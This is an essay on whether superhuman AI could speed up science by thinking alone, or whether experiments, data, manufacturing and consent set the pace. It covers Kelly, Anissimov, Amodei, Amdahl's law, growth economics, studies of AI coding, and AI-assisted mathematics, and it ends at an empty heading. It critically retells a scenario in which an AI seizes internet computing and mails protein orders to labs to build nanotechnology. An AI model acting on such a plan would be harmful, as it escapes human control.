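# Thinkism and the physical bottleneck: how far intelligence alone can speed up science and society

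## Kelly's argument and the first replies

Thinkism is the belief that a sufficiently intelligent mind can solve problems just by thinking about them. Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of *Wired* magazine, named the belief in *Thinkism*, a September 2008 essay on his blog The Technium. He was answering a forecast that science and technology would leap ahead within days once an artificial intelligence became smarter than its makers. Kelly expected such a machine, possibly before 2045, but he doubted it would get much done in its first week, because he thought most of science consists of experiments, construction and waiting.

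The dispute relies on two older terms. The statistician I. J. Good coined "intelligence explosion" in the 1960s. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Singularity Institute (an AI research organisation now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute), explains it as the idea that a sufficiently smart AI could rewrite itself, become smarter still, and repeat the process. "Singularity" names the break in history that might follow. Vernor Vinge's 1993 essay *The Coming Technological Singularity* placed it at the creation of superhuman intelligence, after which existing models of reality would no longer predict anything. The Singularity Institute's definition, which Nova (2004), in *[Prospective] The Singularity Institute* reproduced, compared this with physics at the centre of a black hole. According to the encyclopedia entry *Technological singularity*, the inventor Ray Kurzweil popularised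 2045 as the date of the singularity in a 2005 book. Kurzweil was already arguing with Kelly before the thinkism essay. In *Response to 'The Singularity Is Always Near'* (2006), he told Kelly that the metaphor refers to a black hole's event horizon, past which it is hard to see, and that nobody was claiming infinite progress.

An explosion of machine intelligence could, in principle, happen without a singularity. AI systems might improve one another very fast while hospitals and power stations went on much as before. In 2008, Kelly argued against inferring a singularity from an intelligence explosion.

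### The proteins in the post

In the scenario Kelly attacked, a smarter-than-human AI takes over all the unused computing power on the internet within hours. In a few more hours it works out how artificial proteins fold. It emails rush orders to a dozen laboratories that make custom peptides (short protein chains), and FedEx delivers the peptides two days later. Someone mixes them, and they assemble themselves into a tiny sound-controlled device that can build more advanced nanotechnology (machinery on the scale of molecules).

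Kelly attributed the passage to "Singularitans" and linked it to an essay on the Singularity Institute's website, *Why Work Toward the Singularity?* The LessWrong Wiki's draft page *Singularity paper* lists that essay among Yudkowsky's works, so the scenario is very probably his. Kelly also quoted the essay's claim, which he found revealing, that even humans could probably overcome the difficulties "given hundreds of years to think about it."

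The timetable allows less than a day for thinking and two days for manufacture and delivery. It accounts for physical work but not for failure. It assumes that every protein folds as predicted, every laboratory fills its order correctly, and the mixture works the first time, so no measurement ever leads to a correction in the design. One failed batch would stretch the two days to four or five. Fifty failed batches, which would not be surprising in laboratory work, would stretch the project to months, even with instant redesign between attempts.

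### Kelly's argument, step by step

Kelly first objects that the scenario involves "a confusion between intelligence and work." Some problems, he says, cannot be solved by thought alone because the necessary facts are missing. Nobody will discover how a cell ages, or how telomeres (the protective caps on chromosomes) fall off, by reading all the existing scientific literature and contemplating it. Similarly, nobody could study the records of past nuclear fission experiments and have working fusion a day later. Learning how something works takes a great many experiments, and thinking about the data they might produce is no substitute for collecting it.

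Kelly then adds that experiments on living organisms take at least days, and often months or years, because a cell's metabolism runs at its own rate. This delay is a different obstacle from missing data, although he moves from one to the other within a paragraph. Missing data can be quick to gather, as when a chemist needs the result of a reaction that finishes in seconds, while a researcher can be almost certain of a result and still have to wait ten years to see it. Greater intelligence might reduce the data needed, but it would not shorten a ten-year experiment.

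Kelly uses physics to illustrate the need for equipment, arguing that without a collider, physicists a thousand times smarter would learn nothing new about subatomic particles. He also anticipates the reply that an AI could simulate its experiments. He agrees that it could, and that the simulations could run very fast, but somebody has to test the models against the atoms or cells they represent, and those tests go at the pace of the atoms or cells. He therefore expects "not much" to happen on the day after the first smarter-than-human AI appears.

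Kelly makes three claims, which need different support. The first is that an intelligence that runs no experiments and builds no prototypes "can have thoughts but not results." This is hard to deny for biology and engineering, and it is consistent with the Singularity Institute's scenario, which includes the use of FedEx. The second is that the world "will often" set the pace of innovation. This wording is cautious, and how often the world does so has to be found out field by field. The third is that nothing dramatic follows, so "you can relax." This does not follow from the other two claims. The world may well limit the pace of innovation, but that limit could be far above the current pace. A field whose researchers spend most of the year planning, arguing and applying for money might go several times faster even if cells still divided at their usual rate.

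Kelly has "no doubt" that a super AI can accelerate science. He hopes the acceleration will be significant, and he expects the AI to ask questions no human would ask. But he rules out instant discovery, in "the minute, hour, day or year" such an AI appears. He gives no separate argument for including "year". Showing that biology cannot deliver results in an afternoon is little evidence about what might happen in eleven months, which is a long time in computing or chemistry.

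### What Kelly has written since

Nine years later Kelly repeated the argument, much of it word for word, in *The Myth of a Superhuman AI* (*Wired*, April 2017), also titled *The AI Cargo Cult*. There it is the last of five objections. The other four concern intelligence itself: that it has many dimensions, that human minds are not general-purpose, that copying human thought in another medium would cost too much, and that no dimension of intelligence is infinite. The thinkism argument does not depend on them and would apply equally to a machine that was superhuman in every respect.

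In one of two additions to the 2017 version, Kelly argues that simulation cannot replace experiment. He says a model runs faster than its subject only because it leaves something out, and a complete simulation of a human body, molecule by molecule, would run slower than the body. That is plausible for any computer now imaginable, but it doesn't fully support his conclusion, because a model can leave out a great deal and still predict accurately. Astronomers predict eclipses centuries ahead while ignoring almost everything about the Moon except its mass, position and motion. They can do this because they know which details matter. Biologists often don't know which details matter in a cell, and finding out takes experiments. So the limit on simulation comes mostly from the missing knowledge that Kelly had already described, and it should loosen as that knowledge accumulates.

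He also extends the argument to the intelligence explosion, which he had allowed in 2008 while questioning what would come after it. He says that making a more intelligent machine itself takes experiments, data, and trial and error, and that nobody has shown that thinking hard about intelligence is enough to produce more of it. He is slightly more optimistic than before about the overall speed of science. In 2008 he wrote that the acceleration would "hopefully" be significant, and in 2017 that it would "certainly" be. He closes by saying that he could be wrong and that the probability of some kind of AI singularity is low but above zero.

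Since 2025 Kelly has pointed to other limits on the speed of progress. In *Artificial Intelligences, So Far* (2025), a memo written in November 2024, he called the ability to act in the physical world far more powerful than the ability to answer questions, and judged that organisations would need five to ten years to absorb even the AI they already had. He compared this to electrification, which required companies to redesign their buildings and hierarchies. In *The Periodic Table of Cognition* (September 2025), he likened AI researchers to the early students of electricity, who built working devices on badly mistaken theories and, he thinks, progressed more slowly as a result. In *Three Modes of Cognition* (February 2026), he argued that language models greatly exceeded humans at reasoning from written knowledge but lacked both a reliable sense of how physical objects behave and the ability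 to keep learning from their mistakes.

These later reasons for delay differ from the cell's metabolism because better AI could remove them. Many people are working to give machines a better grasp of the physical world and the ability to learn on the job. Even if they succeed, the machines will still have to wait for the cell. As an argument that AI progress will stay slow, Kelly's recent essays are therefore weaker than his original case and likely to go out of date sooner.

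### How much can a mind infer from what it already has?

The fullest early reply came from Michael Anissimov, a former media director of the Singularity Institute. His general outlook shows in *Building the Everything Machine*, an article on molecular manufacturing, where he found it hard to put any limit on how quickly a superintelligence with such tools could change the world. In *Think Twice* (2013), he divided his disagreement with Kelly into two questions: how hard it is for a particular mind to reach a particular conclusion from given data, and whether anyone can run experiments faster than humans are used to.

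The division is useful because it shows where each side would need a strong case. If experiments must be done in sequence, a project's duration is roughly the number of rounds multiplied by the length of each round. Better inference reduces the number of rounds, while better laboratory technique shortens each one. Kelly's remarks on metabolism concern only the length of a round.

On inference, Anissimov argues that people have often had all the pieces of a discovery for centuries without putting them together. The ancient Egyptians, Greeks and Romans had the materials for a hot-air balloon, he says, yet the first historic flight took place in 1783. This is his best example, because people had cloth and fire but lacked the idea, and they could have tested it within minutes.

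Kelly's other cases are less clear. He says that an Indian text described inoculation against smallpox long before vaccination arrived in 1796, and asks why 2,550 years were not enough to get from one to the other. But he dates the text both to "8th century India" and to around 750 BC. If he meant the 8th century AD, as most readers would assume, the gap is only about a thousand years. He suggests that knowledge of cells may have been missing, but Edward Jenner introduced vaccination without it. Jenner had heard country people's reports that cowpox protected against smallpox, and he tested them by infecting a boy with cowpox and then exposing him to smallpox. Kelly could have cited this as a case where progress came from observation and experiment.

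Lenses are at least 2,700 years old and became widespread around 1280. Anissimov counts "almost 500 years" from then to the discovery of cells in 1665, though his own dates are 385 years apart. A microscope good enough to show cells needs clear glass and accurate grinding, and craftsmen improved both by making a great many lenses. Someone clearly had the idea for the Antikythera mechanism, a Greek astronomical calculator of about 100 BC with some thirty bronze gears, but for the next 1,400 years craftsmen may have lacked customers, workshops or a way of passing on the skill. Anissimov allows that the society may have been too small to sustain such work, and says that nobody knows.

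The historical record supports a modest version of Anissimov's point. Useful combinations of known facts do go unnoticed, and a better reader would find some of them sooner. But the record gives no way to estimate how many remain unnoticed now, or whether a treatment for ageing is among them. Anissimov claims only that nobody can say with confidence that extending life indefinitely would be hard for a superintelligence, not that it would be easy. He also grants that any conclusion requires some minimum of information, which is most of what Kelly needs to argue that thought alone is not enough.

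Anissimov's example of how little evidence can be enough is a portrait of Napoleon reduced to a grid of 6 by 7 pixels, which half the people in one study recognised. He estimates that it contains about 168 bits of information, which corresponds to 42 pixels with 16 possible shades, or 4 bits, each. A bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question, and picking one candidate out of N equally likely ones takes log₂ N bits. Singling out one person among eight billion therefore takes only 33 bits, far fewer than the portrait contains. But the people in the study had seen Napoleon before. They only had to match the picture to a face they remembered, and it would have given them almost no information about a man they had never seen. The example shows how little new evidence a mind needs when the right answer is already on its list of candidates, but Kelly's complaint is that nobody has such a list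 for ageing.

Yudkowsky had addressed this problem in a short story, *That Alien Message*, in May 2008, four months before Kelly's essay. The story repeats the Singularity Institute's scenario with humans in the role of the AI. Humans in the story have an average IQ of 140. One night the stars begin to flicker in a pattern that turns out to encode pictures, sent years apart from outside the universe. Humanity is a simulation on an alien computer, and its makers think enormously more slowly than it does. Generations of scientists work out what each picture implies about the geometry and physics of the world outside. They eventually persuade the aliens to give them access to the alien internet, solve the aliens' equivalent of protein folding, and get an unsuspecting alien to mix some vials that arrive in the mail. All this takes three days for the aliens and half a billion years for the humans.

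Outside the story, Yudkowsky draws a moral about efficiency. He says an ideal reasoner watching a falling apple through a webcam would have general relativity among its hypotheses by the third frame. He is claiming only that such a mind would think of the theory early, and he says himself that it might not be the leading hypothesis. Confirming the theory would take far better measurements, because for an apple near the ground general relativity departs from Newton's theory by roughly one part in a billion, which no webcam could register.

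Read that way, the story makes a fair point against anyone who treats the present rate of scientific inference as a law of nature. Human scientists do not extract all that their data contain, and a civilisation with half a billion years to think would extract much more. But the story is weak evidence about the real world because it is fiction, and its author decided that the inferences would be right. It also assumes that the thing to be inferred has a short description. A reader commenting on *Q&A with Michael Littman on risks from AI* made this assumption explicit, saying that one could probably work out the physics of our universe from very little observation "given a simplicity prior and lots of computing power." A simplicity prior is a rule that gives shorter descriptions a higher probability before any evidence comes in. It suits fundamental physics, where a few equations cover a great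 deal, but helps much less with a human cell, whose workings include billions of years of evolutionary accidents. A mind could know all of physics and still have to look to see which proteins a particular tumour makes. Even the humans in the story rely on observation, in a sense, because at the decisive moment they read the aliens' physics papers and so benefit from experiments that others had already done.

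### Can experiments go faster?

Anissimov names four ways to beat the human rate of experimentation: run each experiment faster, learn more from each one, run many in parallel, and choose better ones.

Anissimov suggests speeding up experiments by shrinking the apparatus. Instead of dropping weights from the Leaning Tower of Pisa, one could drop a grain of diamond inside a microscopic vacuum chamber. Falling time grows with the square root of the height, so a fall of 56 metres takes about 3.4 seconds and a fall of one millimetre about 0.014 seconds, some 240 times less. This works because a short fall obeys the same law as a long one. But cells are already small, and using fewer of them does not make each one divide sooner. Anissimov also proposes building chemical networks that imitate the cell's processes at higher speed. Such a network would be a model of a cell, and Kelly had already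 pointed out that someone must check models against the real thing.

Getting more from each experiment is a sounder idea. Anissimov says better sensors might let researchers learn from ten cells what now takes a million. To support running experiments in parallel, he cites a screening machine that carries out 1,536 chemical tests at once, using 23 nanolitres of each compound. He imagines warehouses full of these machines, though someone would have to build the warehouses. The machines would produce more results per day, but the first result would take just as long. When the design of each experiment depends on the result of the last, extra machines can only try several guesses at once.

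Intelligence ought to help most in choosing experiments. Anissimov writes that a higher intelligence might need ten experiments where a lesser one needs a thousand. He gives no evidence for this ratio, but suppose it is right, and that each experiment takes a year and has to wait for the one before. The higher intelligence would then finish in ten years instead of a thousand. With a gain that large, it would be a mistake to tell the public to relax, but ten years is still far longer than the two days in the Singularity Institute's scenario.

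Anissimov makes a related argument, which Kelly never answers, that the number of experiments a goal requires depends on how one frames the goal. To stop ageing, researchers might not need to understand the cell completely, because it could be enough to repair damage faster than it builds up. Anissimov thinks present knowledge might even be enough for that. The "many generations of experiments" that Kelly expects may be needed for only one of several routes. Still, researchers would have to test a repair therapy in bodies as they age, which happens in real time.

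Anissimov also appeals to the Second World War, which he credits with producing radar, jet aircraft, ballistic missiles, nuclear weapons and general-purpose computers within six years. He guesses that the rate of innovation was three or four times the pre-war rate. His list slightly overstates the war's effect, since Britain had radar stations on its coast before the fighting began and a German jet flew in August 1939. But he is right that societies can speed up experimental work. He attributes the wartime increase to more military money, more trained scientists, harder work and gatherings of brilliant people. An AI could match or exceed most of these by copying itself into a million tireless researchers. However, the money went largely into factories, reactors and test ranges, which extra copies of a program do not supply.

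The rest of Anissimov's reply is about speed of thought. He imagines minds running ten million times faster than human ones and says that the calendar of such a being "might be measured in microseconds rather than months." At that speed, in the scenario where the proteins come by post, the two-day delivery would last about 55,000 years from the AI's point of view. The AI could do a great deal of planning in that time, and its next order would surely be better, but the parcel would not come any sooner. If the proteins failed to assemble, the AI would have to wait another 55,000 subjective years. Anissimov compares humans with squirrels, whose sense of time has no bearing on what people can accomplish. That is true, but an oak grows no faster for a forester than for a squirrel. The forester's advantage is that he knows which trees to plant and can build with materials other than oak.

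## How one slow step limits a faster process

Kelly's essay moved quickly between missing facts, slow cells and the need for a collider. A faster thinker would get past some of these obstacles more easily than others, so it helps to take them separately. Four questions cover most of the ground:

- Do people already have the information the answer depends on, or does someone still have to collect it?
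- How long is the feedback time, from trying something to learning whether it worked?
- What does someone have to build or move?
- Whose consent does the project need?

The answers are easiest for mathematics and hardest for diplomacy, so "like mathematics" and "like diplomacy" are convenient names for the two ends of a scale. Someone trying to prove a theorem already has the axioms and definitions, needs no equipment but a computer, which can check a fully formal proof quickly, and faces nobody who can veto a correct proof. A negotiator doesn't know what the other government would settle for, and that government may not know either. An offer can wait months for a reply, and a treaty can take years to show whether it will hold. Soldiers have to leave and goods have to cross borders, and any party can refuse.

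Most fields lie in between, and rarely at the same point on all four questions. Particle physicists may wait decades for a collider, but once it runs, each collision takes far less than a second. A drug company can make a batch of pills in an afternoon but then has to follow patients for years. The remedies also differ, since more robots would help build the collider but would not shorten the five years it takes to measure five-year survival.

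### Two other lists of obstacles

Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, used an idea from economics to draw up a similar list in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024). An air force that has run out of planes gains little by hiring more pilots, and Amodei asked what would limit progress in the same way once intelligence was plentiful. He imagined millions of copies of a system smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, working at ten to a hundred times human speed. They would still be limited by the speed of the outside world, a lack of data, the intrinsic complexity of some systems, constraints from people and their laws, and the laws of physics. He thought it implausible that such a system would transform the world within days, and equally implausible that it would add very little.

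In *When Scientific Cognition Is No Longer Scarce*, Nathan DeBardeleben (2026) of Los Alamos National Laboratory supposes that machines are better, faster and cheaper than people at nearly every scientific task a computer can do, and considers what would then limit science. In what he calls the "scarcity inversion", hypotheses, code and analysis become abundant, and four other things become scarce: selection (choosing which questions deserve further work), physical access to instruments and materials, validation (establishing what the evidence supports), and institutional choice (a decision that some accountable body has to make).

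| Question | Amodei's limits | DeBardeleben's scarcities |
|---|---|---|
| Information in hand | Need for data; intrinsic complexity | Physical access |
| Feedback time | Speed of the outside world | Validation |
| Things to build or move | Speed of the outside world; physical laws | Physical access |
| Consent | Constraints from humans | Institutional choice |

Intrinsic complexity has a similar practical effect to missing data. In a chaotic system, such as three bodies orbiting one another, a tiny error in the starting measurements grows until the forecast is useless. Even a better forecaster would need far more accurate measurements to predict only a little further ahead.

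The table has no row for selection because selection is itself a kind of thinking. DeBardeleben therefore considers an objection to his own argument, that choosing and checking should also take less effort with capable agents because both involve reasoning. He answers that some tasks depend on things inference cannot supply, such as measurements nobody has made and authority, which has to come from an institution.

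The answer works for measurements and authority, but much less well for selection and validation. If an AI ranks proposed experiments better than a committee does, or finds the error in an analysis sooner than a referee would, then selection and much of validation would no longer be scarce. Instrument time would still be scarce, as would people willing to sign off and take the blame.

DeBardeleben's own example shows how much a laboratory could gain from better selection. He imagines a search for a material that can survive an extreme environment. AI agents propose 10,000 compositions, simulations reduce them to 40, the programme picks six to make, and the instrument schedule has room to measure two. Ten times as many proposals would still end in two measurements. If one composition in a thousand would work, two picked at random would include a success about once in 500 campaigns. If better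 selection gave each pick a one-in-four chance, the same two measurements would find a working material 44% of the time, or about 200 times as often.

### Amdahl's law

The standard way to calculate the effect of a slow step comes from computing, where Gene Amdahl, a designer of mainframes, made the underlying argument in 1967. Let p be the fraction of a job's original time that goes on the part one can speed up, and let s be the factor by which that part gets faster. The whole job then gets faster by

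1 / ((1 − p) + p/s).

The denominator is the new duration as a fraction of the old one. The unimproved part still takes 1 − p, and the improved part now takes p/s instead of p. As s grows without limit, p/s approaches zero and the speed-up approaches 1/(1 − p).

If a project lasts 100 days and thinking takes 30 of them, infinitely fast thinking reduces it to 70 days, a speed-up of 1.43 times. If thinking takes 90 of the 100 days, the project shrinks to ten days and the speed-up is tenfold. Most of that tenfold gain comes from the first hundredfold increase in thinking speed. Thinking ten times faster makes the whole project 5.3 times faster, a hundred times faster makes it 9.2 times faster, and a thousand times faster makes it only 9.9 times faster.

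Better thinking alone, with the work otherwise organised as now, can make a field move a hundred times faster only if everything else takes up no more than 1% of the time. That is a lot to assume about biology. But the formula still allows for large speedups, since a p of 90% would put ten years of progress into one.

It is hard to estimate p because it is a share of calendar time, while most records measure hours of labour. Suppose a biologist spends an hour preparing a cell culture, then nine hours reading and analysing during the week it takes to grow. Thinking accounts for 90% of her working hours, but even if it became instantaneous, she would still have to wait a week for the culture.

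### When one input can partly replace another

Amdahl's law assumes that each project takes a fixed amount of thinking and a fixed amount of waiting. In practice, one can sometimes replace the other. A careful simulation can make an experiment unnecessary, and a cheap enough experiment can replace a lot of theorising. Economists describe such trade-offs with a constant elasticity of substitution (CES) production function, where the elasticity measures how easily one input can replace the other.

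With thinking T, physical work W and equal weights, output is

Y = (½T^θ + ½W^θ)^(1/θ),

and the elasticity σ equals 1/(1 − θ). When σ is 0.5, θ is −1, and the formula becomes 2/(1/T + 1/W), the harmonic mean of the two inputs. Start with one unit of each, which gives an output of 1, then let T grow without limit while W stays put. The term 1/T disappears and output rises to 2, where it stops. Benjamin Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, points out that Amdahl's law is a harmonic mean as well, so it amounts to the special case σ = 0.5, and equal weights correspond to a p of 50%.

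At σ = 1 the formula becomes the square root of T times W. A hundred times the thinking then gives ten times the output, a million times gives a thousand times, and output has no ceiling.

An elasticity below 1 puts a ceiling on output, and the height of that ceiling also matters. With equal weights, the ceiling as a multiple of present output is 2 raised to the power σ/(1 − σ), where σ is the elasticity. The multiple is 1.26 at an elasticity of 0.25, 8 at 0.75, and 512 at 0.9, and a ceiling as high as 512 would hardly limit growth for some time.

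Limited evidence suggests that the elasticity in research is low. Jones cites a 2019 study he wrote with Mohammad Ahmadpoor, covering hundreds of scientific and technical fields. They found θ below zero in every field and close to −1 in the median field, which means an elasticity of about 0.5. They estimated this from differences between the people on research teams, but replacing a weak co-author with a strong one may not resemble adding a million AI researchers to a laboratory. Jones also points out that his computer takes a minute to run a regression that would take him a lifetime by hand, yet economists do not understand the economy millions of times better than they used to, so other steps must have limited their progress.

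### Weak links and explosive growth

Economists use the term "weak link" for a necessary input that other inputs cannot replace. In 2019 Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones applied the idea to AI and economic growth. In their model, machines do some of the economy's tasks and people do the rest. If the elasticity of substitution between tasks is below 1, total output rises only by a finite amount even if machines become infinitely productive at their tasks. As the machine-made part gets cheaper, people spend a smaller share of their income on it and a larger share on the slow tasks. Economists call this pattern Baumol's cost disease. A string quartet needs as many players as it did in 1800, while a shirt takes much less labor to make, so concerts have become expensive compared with shirts.

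The ceiling applies to a fixed list of automated tasks. It rises as machines take over new ones, and a model of this kind can even produce explosive growth once machines do every essential task. The outcome therefore depends on how fast the list grows. Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti later fitted a weak-link model to the history of automation in the United States. In their projections, growth accelerates so gradually that it takes decades to make much difference, because output still depends on tasks in which people improve slowly.

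Benjamin Jones adds that slow steps hold back research within each field, and slow fields in turn hold back the economy. Even so, small accelerations add up. Jones estimates that if productivity growth rose from 1.8% to 2.6% a year, living standards would rise about 50-fold over 150 years.

In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2022), the philosopher David Thorstad applies the same reasoning to the intelligence explosion. He disputes the claim that self-improving AI will quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than the average person, and bottlenecks are one of his five objections. Following Aghion and colleagues, he observes that if nine-tenths of an algorithm's component processes can speed up and the rest cannot, the algorithm can become at most ten times faster. His other objections are that such an extraordinary claim needs extraordinary evidence, that good ideas get harder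 to find, that resources and physical laws set limits, and that intelligence grows more slowly than the computing power behind it.

This is Amdahl's law with a p of 90%, provided that "nine-tenths" refers to the running time and not to the number of components. Thorstad then applies it to self-improvement as a whole, which needs energy, mining, equipment and factories as well as ideas, and doubts that all of these could become thousands of times more efficient overnight. That seems right. But he sums up by saying that a single bottleneck would be enough to "halt" an intelligence explosion, which his arithmetic doesn't support, because the process still runs ten times faster. The limit also rises if the faster process yields improvements to the slow tenth. The argument rules out unlimited acceleration while any necessary step keeps its old pace, so someone who predicts an explosion needs to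 explain how the power stations and chip factories speed up too.

### Code written and code released

Software is a good place to look for weak links because programmers leave a dated record at every stage. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. The study matched each developer who adopted an AI coding tool with a similarly active developer from the same calendar week a year earlier. The tools came in three generations: autocomplete, agents that write code alongside the developer, and agents that work unattended.

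Developers who used all three increased their lines of code about seventeenfold, but they made 180% more commits (saved bundles of related changes), were active in 50% more projects and put out 30% more releases. Someone has to review the changes, merge them and decide that the product is ready before it is released, and Demirer and colleagues think these human steps account for most of the shrinkage in the gains. They estimate an elasticity of 0.25 between what AI produces at one stage and the human effort needed at the next. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026), a study of a company under a "2x" mandate, gives the same explanation in its title.

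Amdahl's law can turn these figures into an estimate of the share p. If writing code became 2.8 times faster and releases came 1.3 times as often, then p is 36%, and infinitely fast coding would raise releases by at most 56%. That 36% is only an illustration. Counting lines of code instead of commits lowers it to 24%, while a one-step CES formula with an elasticity of 0.25 raises it to 57% and lowers the maximum gain to 33%. None of these numbers measures how developers spend their time. A commit is not a fixed quantity of work, and a release may now contain more than it used to. The calculation also assumes that the agents speed up only the first stage, but they help with later stages too. And some of the extra code probably went into projects that nobody planned to release.

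The shrinkage seems well supported, and it continues after release. Demirer and colleagues looked at four places where people get software, including the Apple and Google app stores. The number of new apps rose from mid-2025, though only barely on one of the four. Total use of new apps in their first three months did not rise on any of them. The additional apps may be poor, or users may need time to find them, and the data are not enough to tell which. The study leaves out software that companies write for their own use, where the results might be better.

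### Working around the slow step

The main objection to these calculations is that the shares do not stay fixed. When one step takes almost no time, people rearrange the work to use it more. The project with 30 days of thinking might spend its other 70 days on seven ten-day experiments, each depending on the one before. If thinking took no time and the researchers still ran all seven, the speed-up would be 1.43 times. If they used the extra thinking to plan so well that three experiments were enough, the project would take 30 days and the speed-up would be 3.3 times. This is Anissimov's point about choosing better experiments, which Amdahl's law leaves out because it treats the amount of other work as fixed.

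Laboratories can also move money from machines to other work. Jones assumes that machines account for a third of research spending and that the elasticity is 0.5. Infinitely productive machines would then make progress 1.5 times faster if spending on everything else stayed the same. But the machines would cost almost nothing per task, so the freed third of the budget could buy 50% more of the remaining work. Together, the two gains would make progress 2.25 times faster (1.5 × 1.5), the figure Jones reports.

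In Jones's model, giving AI more kinds of task speeds up progress far more than making it smarter. If machines also took over a quarter of human researchers' tasks, progress could go up to four times faster. If they took over 90%, the limit would be 225 times. But these figures assume that every research machine, including telescopes, centrifuges and particle accelerators, becomes infinitely productive. If AI improves only half of the machine tasks and people keep doing their own, infinite intelligence speeds up progress by a factor of just 1.44.

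Amodei thinks the other limits will hold intelligence back at first, but that it will increasingly "route around" them, for instance by finding ways to learn from cells in a dish what now requires live animals, or by improving the clinical trial system. Some commenters in a LessWrong discussion of his essay thought even this too cautious. One could not see how anyone could be confident that these bottlenecks were unavoidable, given far more intellectual labour than civilisation has ever spent on any topic. Another suggested that humanoid robots alone could speed up experiments at least tenfold.

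The first commenter is right that confidence would be misplaced, but more intellectual labour helps with some delays more than others. A queue for a microscope results from how people have chosen to spend money, and they can shorten it by spending differently. Measuring a five-year survival rate takes five years by definition, and the way around the wait is to find something measurable in the first month that predicts survival. Showing that it does means following at least one set of patients for the full five years, unless suitable records already exist. Reorganisation also takes time, as Kelly's comparison with electrification suggests.

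People can also skip a slow step. *On Autopilot?* (2026) compared code contributions to open-source projects by people working alone, by AI alone, and by people using AI. Contributions from people using AI closed fastest, most of them without explicit review. Within this group, contributors with little or no stake in a project got approval with less scrutiny than its core members did. This may be harmless, since people may give AI the easy jobs, which need less checking. But if the review was there to catch mistakes, skipping it does not show that reviewing has become faster, and somebody may find the mistakes later, after users have installed the software.

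### A different claim: that intelligence itself runs out

In March 2026 François Chollet, an AI researcher known for his work on measuring machine intelligence, conjectured that intelligence itself has a maximum. This resembles the bottleneck argument but is a separate claim. He thinks of intelligence as the efficiency with which a mind converts information into skill, and efficiency has an upper limit. He compared raising it to making a ball rounder, since at some point the ball is already nearly spherical. He thinks individual people have not reached the limit, and that machines will also have greater speed and perfect recall. But he thinks people can already get most of those advantages from notebooks, computers and other tools.

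Kelly and Amodei could be right even if intelligence had no upper limit. Amodei's phrase "decreasing marginal returns to intelligence" makes his argument easy to confuse with Chollet's, but on his account the returns decrease because data, time and consent run short, and greater intelligence would become valuable again if there were more of them. Chollet's argument doesn't depend on these shortages and could be right even if every experiment were instant and free. On his account, ending the shortages would make little or no difference to the value of greater intelligence.

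A limit on intelligence can be hard to tell apart from a limit on information. If a more capable AI forecasts elections no better than a good human team does, both may be reasoning about as well as anything can. But the remaining error may also be irreducible, meaning that no forecaster could remove it with the information available, and then the result is not evidence of a limit on intelligence. Better polls would not settle the question, since they should help both the AI and the humans. A fairer test needs a problem where the available information is known to be enough, such as chess, where the whole position is on the board. Computers play chess so much better than the best humans that human play was evidently far from optimal. Chess engines also search millions of positions, and Chollet might attribute the difference to speed, but no grandmaster could do that search with a notebook.

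Thorstad's objection that intelligence grows more slowly than computing power resembles Chollet's claim, but it has its own weakness. He relies on a survey that found exponential increases in computing brought only linear gains, including in chess ratings. Those ratings use the Elo scale, on which every 400 points multiply a player's expected odds by ten, so a linear gain in rating is exponential growth in the odds of winning. At least in chess, whether the returns to computing look small or large depends on whether one measures ratings or odds.

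## Mathematics: where thought goes furthest

If thinkism holds in any field, it should hold in mathematics. As in chess, all the needed information is available from the start, although the axioms leave some statements undecided. DeBardeleben describes pure mathematics and parts of theoretical computer science as science that fits entirely inside a computer, because the computer can hold the problem, generate the attempts and run the decisive check.

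### Generating and checking

FunSearch, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2023, is an early example of this kind of work. Someone writes an evaluator, a program that scores any candidate answer. A language model then writes a short program meant to produce a good answer, the computer runs it, and the evaluator scores the result. The system discards programs that crash or break the rules and gives the best of the rest back to the language model as examples to improve on. The cycle then repeats.

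One of FunSearch's targets was the cap set problem, which is to find the largest number of points that can be chosen from a grid with three positions along each dimension without any three lying on a line. Large sets are hard to find but easy to check, because any two points determine the third point on their line, and the evaluator only has to check whether that point is in the set. A set of 500 points has about 125,000 pairs, which a laptop can check in under a second. FunSearch produced the largest improvement in 20 years to the known lower bound on how fast the largest sets grow as dimensions are added.

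Its successor AlphaEvolve, which edits larger programs in the same way, found a way to multiply two 4-by-4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications. The schoolbook method takes 64. Volker Strassen's 1969 method takes 49, and nobody had improved on that for such matrices in 56 years.

The degree-diameter problem gives some idea of the pace since then. It asks for the largest network in which no node has more than a given number of links and any node can reach any other within a given number of steps. Mathematicians keep a public table of the largest known networks for 126 combinations of these two limits. DeBardeleben counted 192 record replacements in the table's log for 2026 up to 7 October, across 80 of the 126 combinations. He warns that the log is incomplete for earlier years and that the timing does not prove AI caused the burst. The count also doesn't measure how much larger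 the new networks are, and showing that any of them is the largest possible would require a separate proof.

### Lean as the checker

A theorem can cover infinitely many cases, so an evaluator cannot check them one by one. Mathematicians use Lean, a programming language for writing proofs. Its core program, the kernel, accepts a step only if it follows by fixed rules from the axioms or earlier results. Mathlib is a shared library of results already proved in Lean.

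Translating ordinary proofs into Lean used to be slow work. The Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) describes a project on the prime number theorem, which gives the rate at which primes become rarer among larger numbers. The organisers drew up a "blueprint", a map of the statements in the proof and how they depend on one another. Software engineers with a few free hours at the weekend volunteered to take on one statement each.

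A language model that writes Lean can do this itself, using the error messages to correct its attempts as FunSearch used scores. The checker also helps in training, since proofs that pass give developers correct examples that nobody has to mark by hand. But a fast checker would be of little use without the intelligence to find the few proofs worth trying. If every step offered ten plausible moves, there would be 10³⁰ possible proofs of thirty steps, far too many to check.

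People still have to check that the statement in the Lean code is the one they meant to prove. In late 2025, for example, the company Harmonic announced that its model had taken six hours to solve number 124 of the more than a thousand problems left by the mathematician Paul Erdős. A proof checker accepted the result. But as Spektrum's *KI-Beweis* (2025) reports, Thomas Bloom, who runs the website that collects the problems, pointed out that there were two versions of the problem and the model had solved the easier one. The Fields medalist Terence Tao added that Erdős had left out a hypothesis in two of his three papers on the problem, so this version followed from a known result. Ten days earlier, OpenAI had presented solutions to ten Erdős problems, which turned out to be overlooked work that its model had found online.

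### From one conjecture to 372 results

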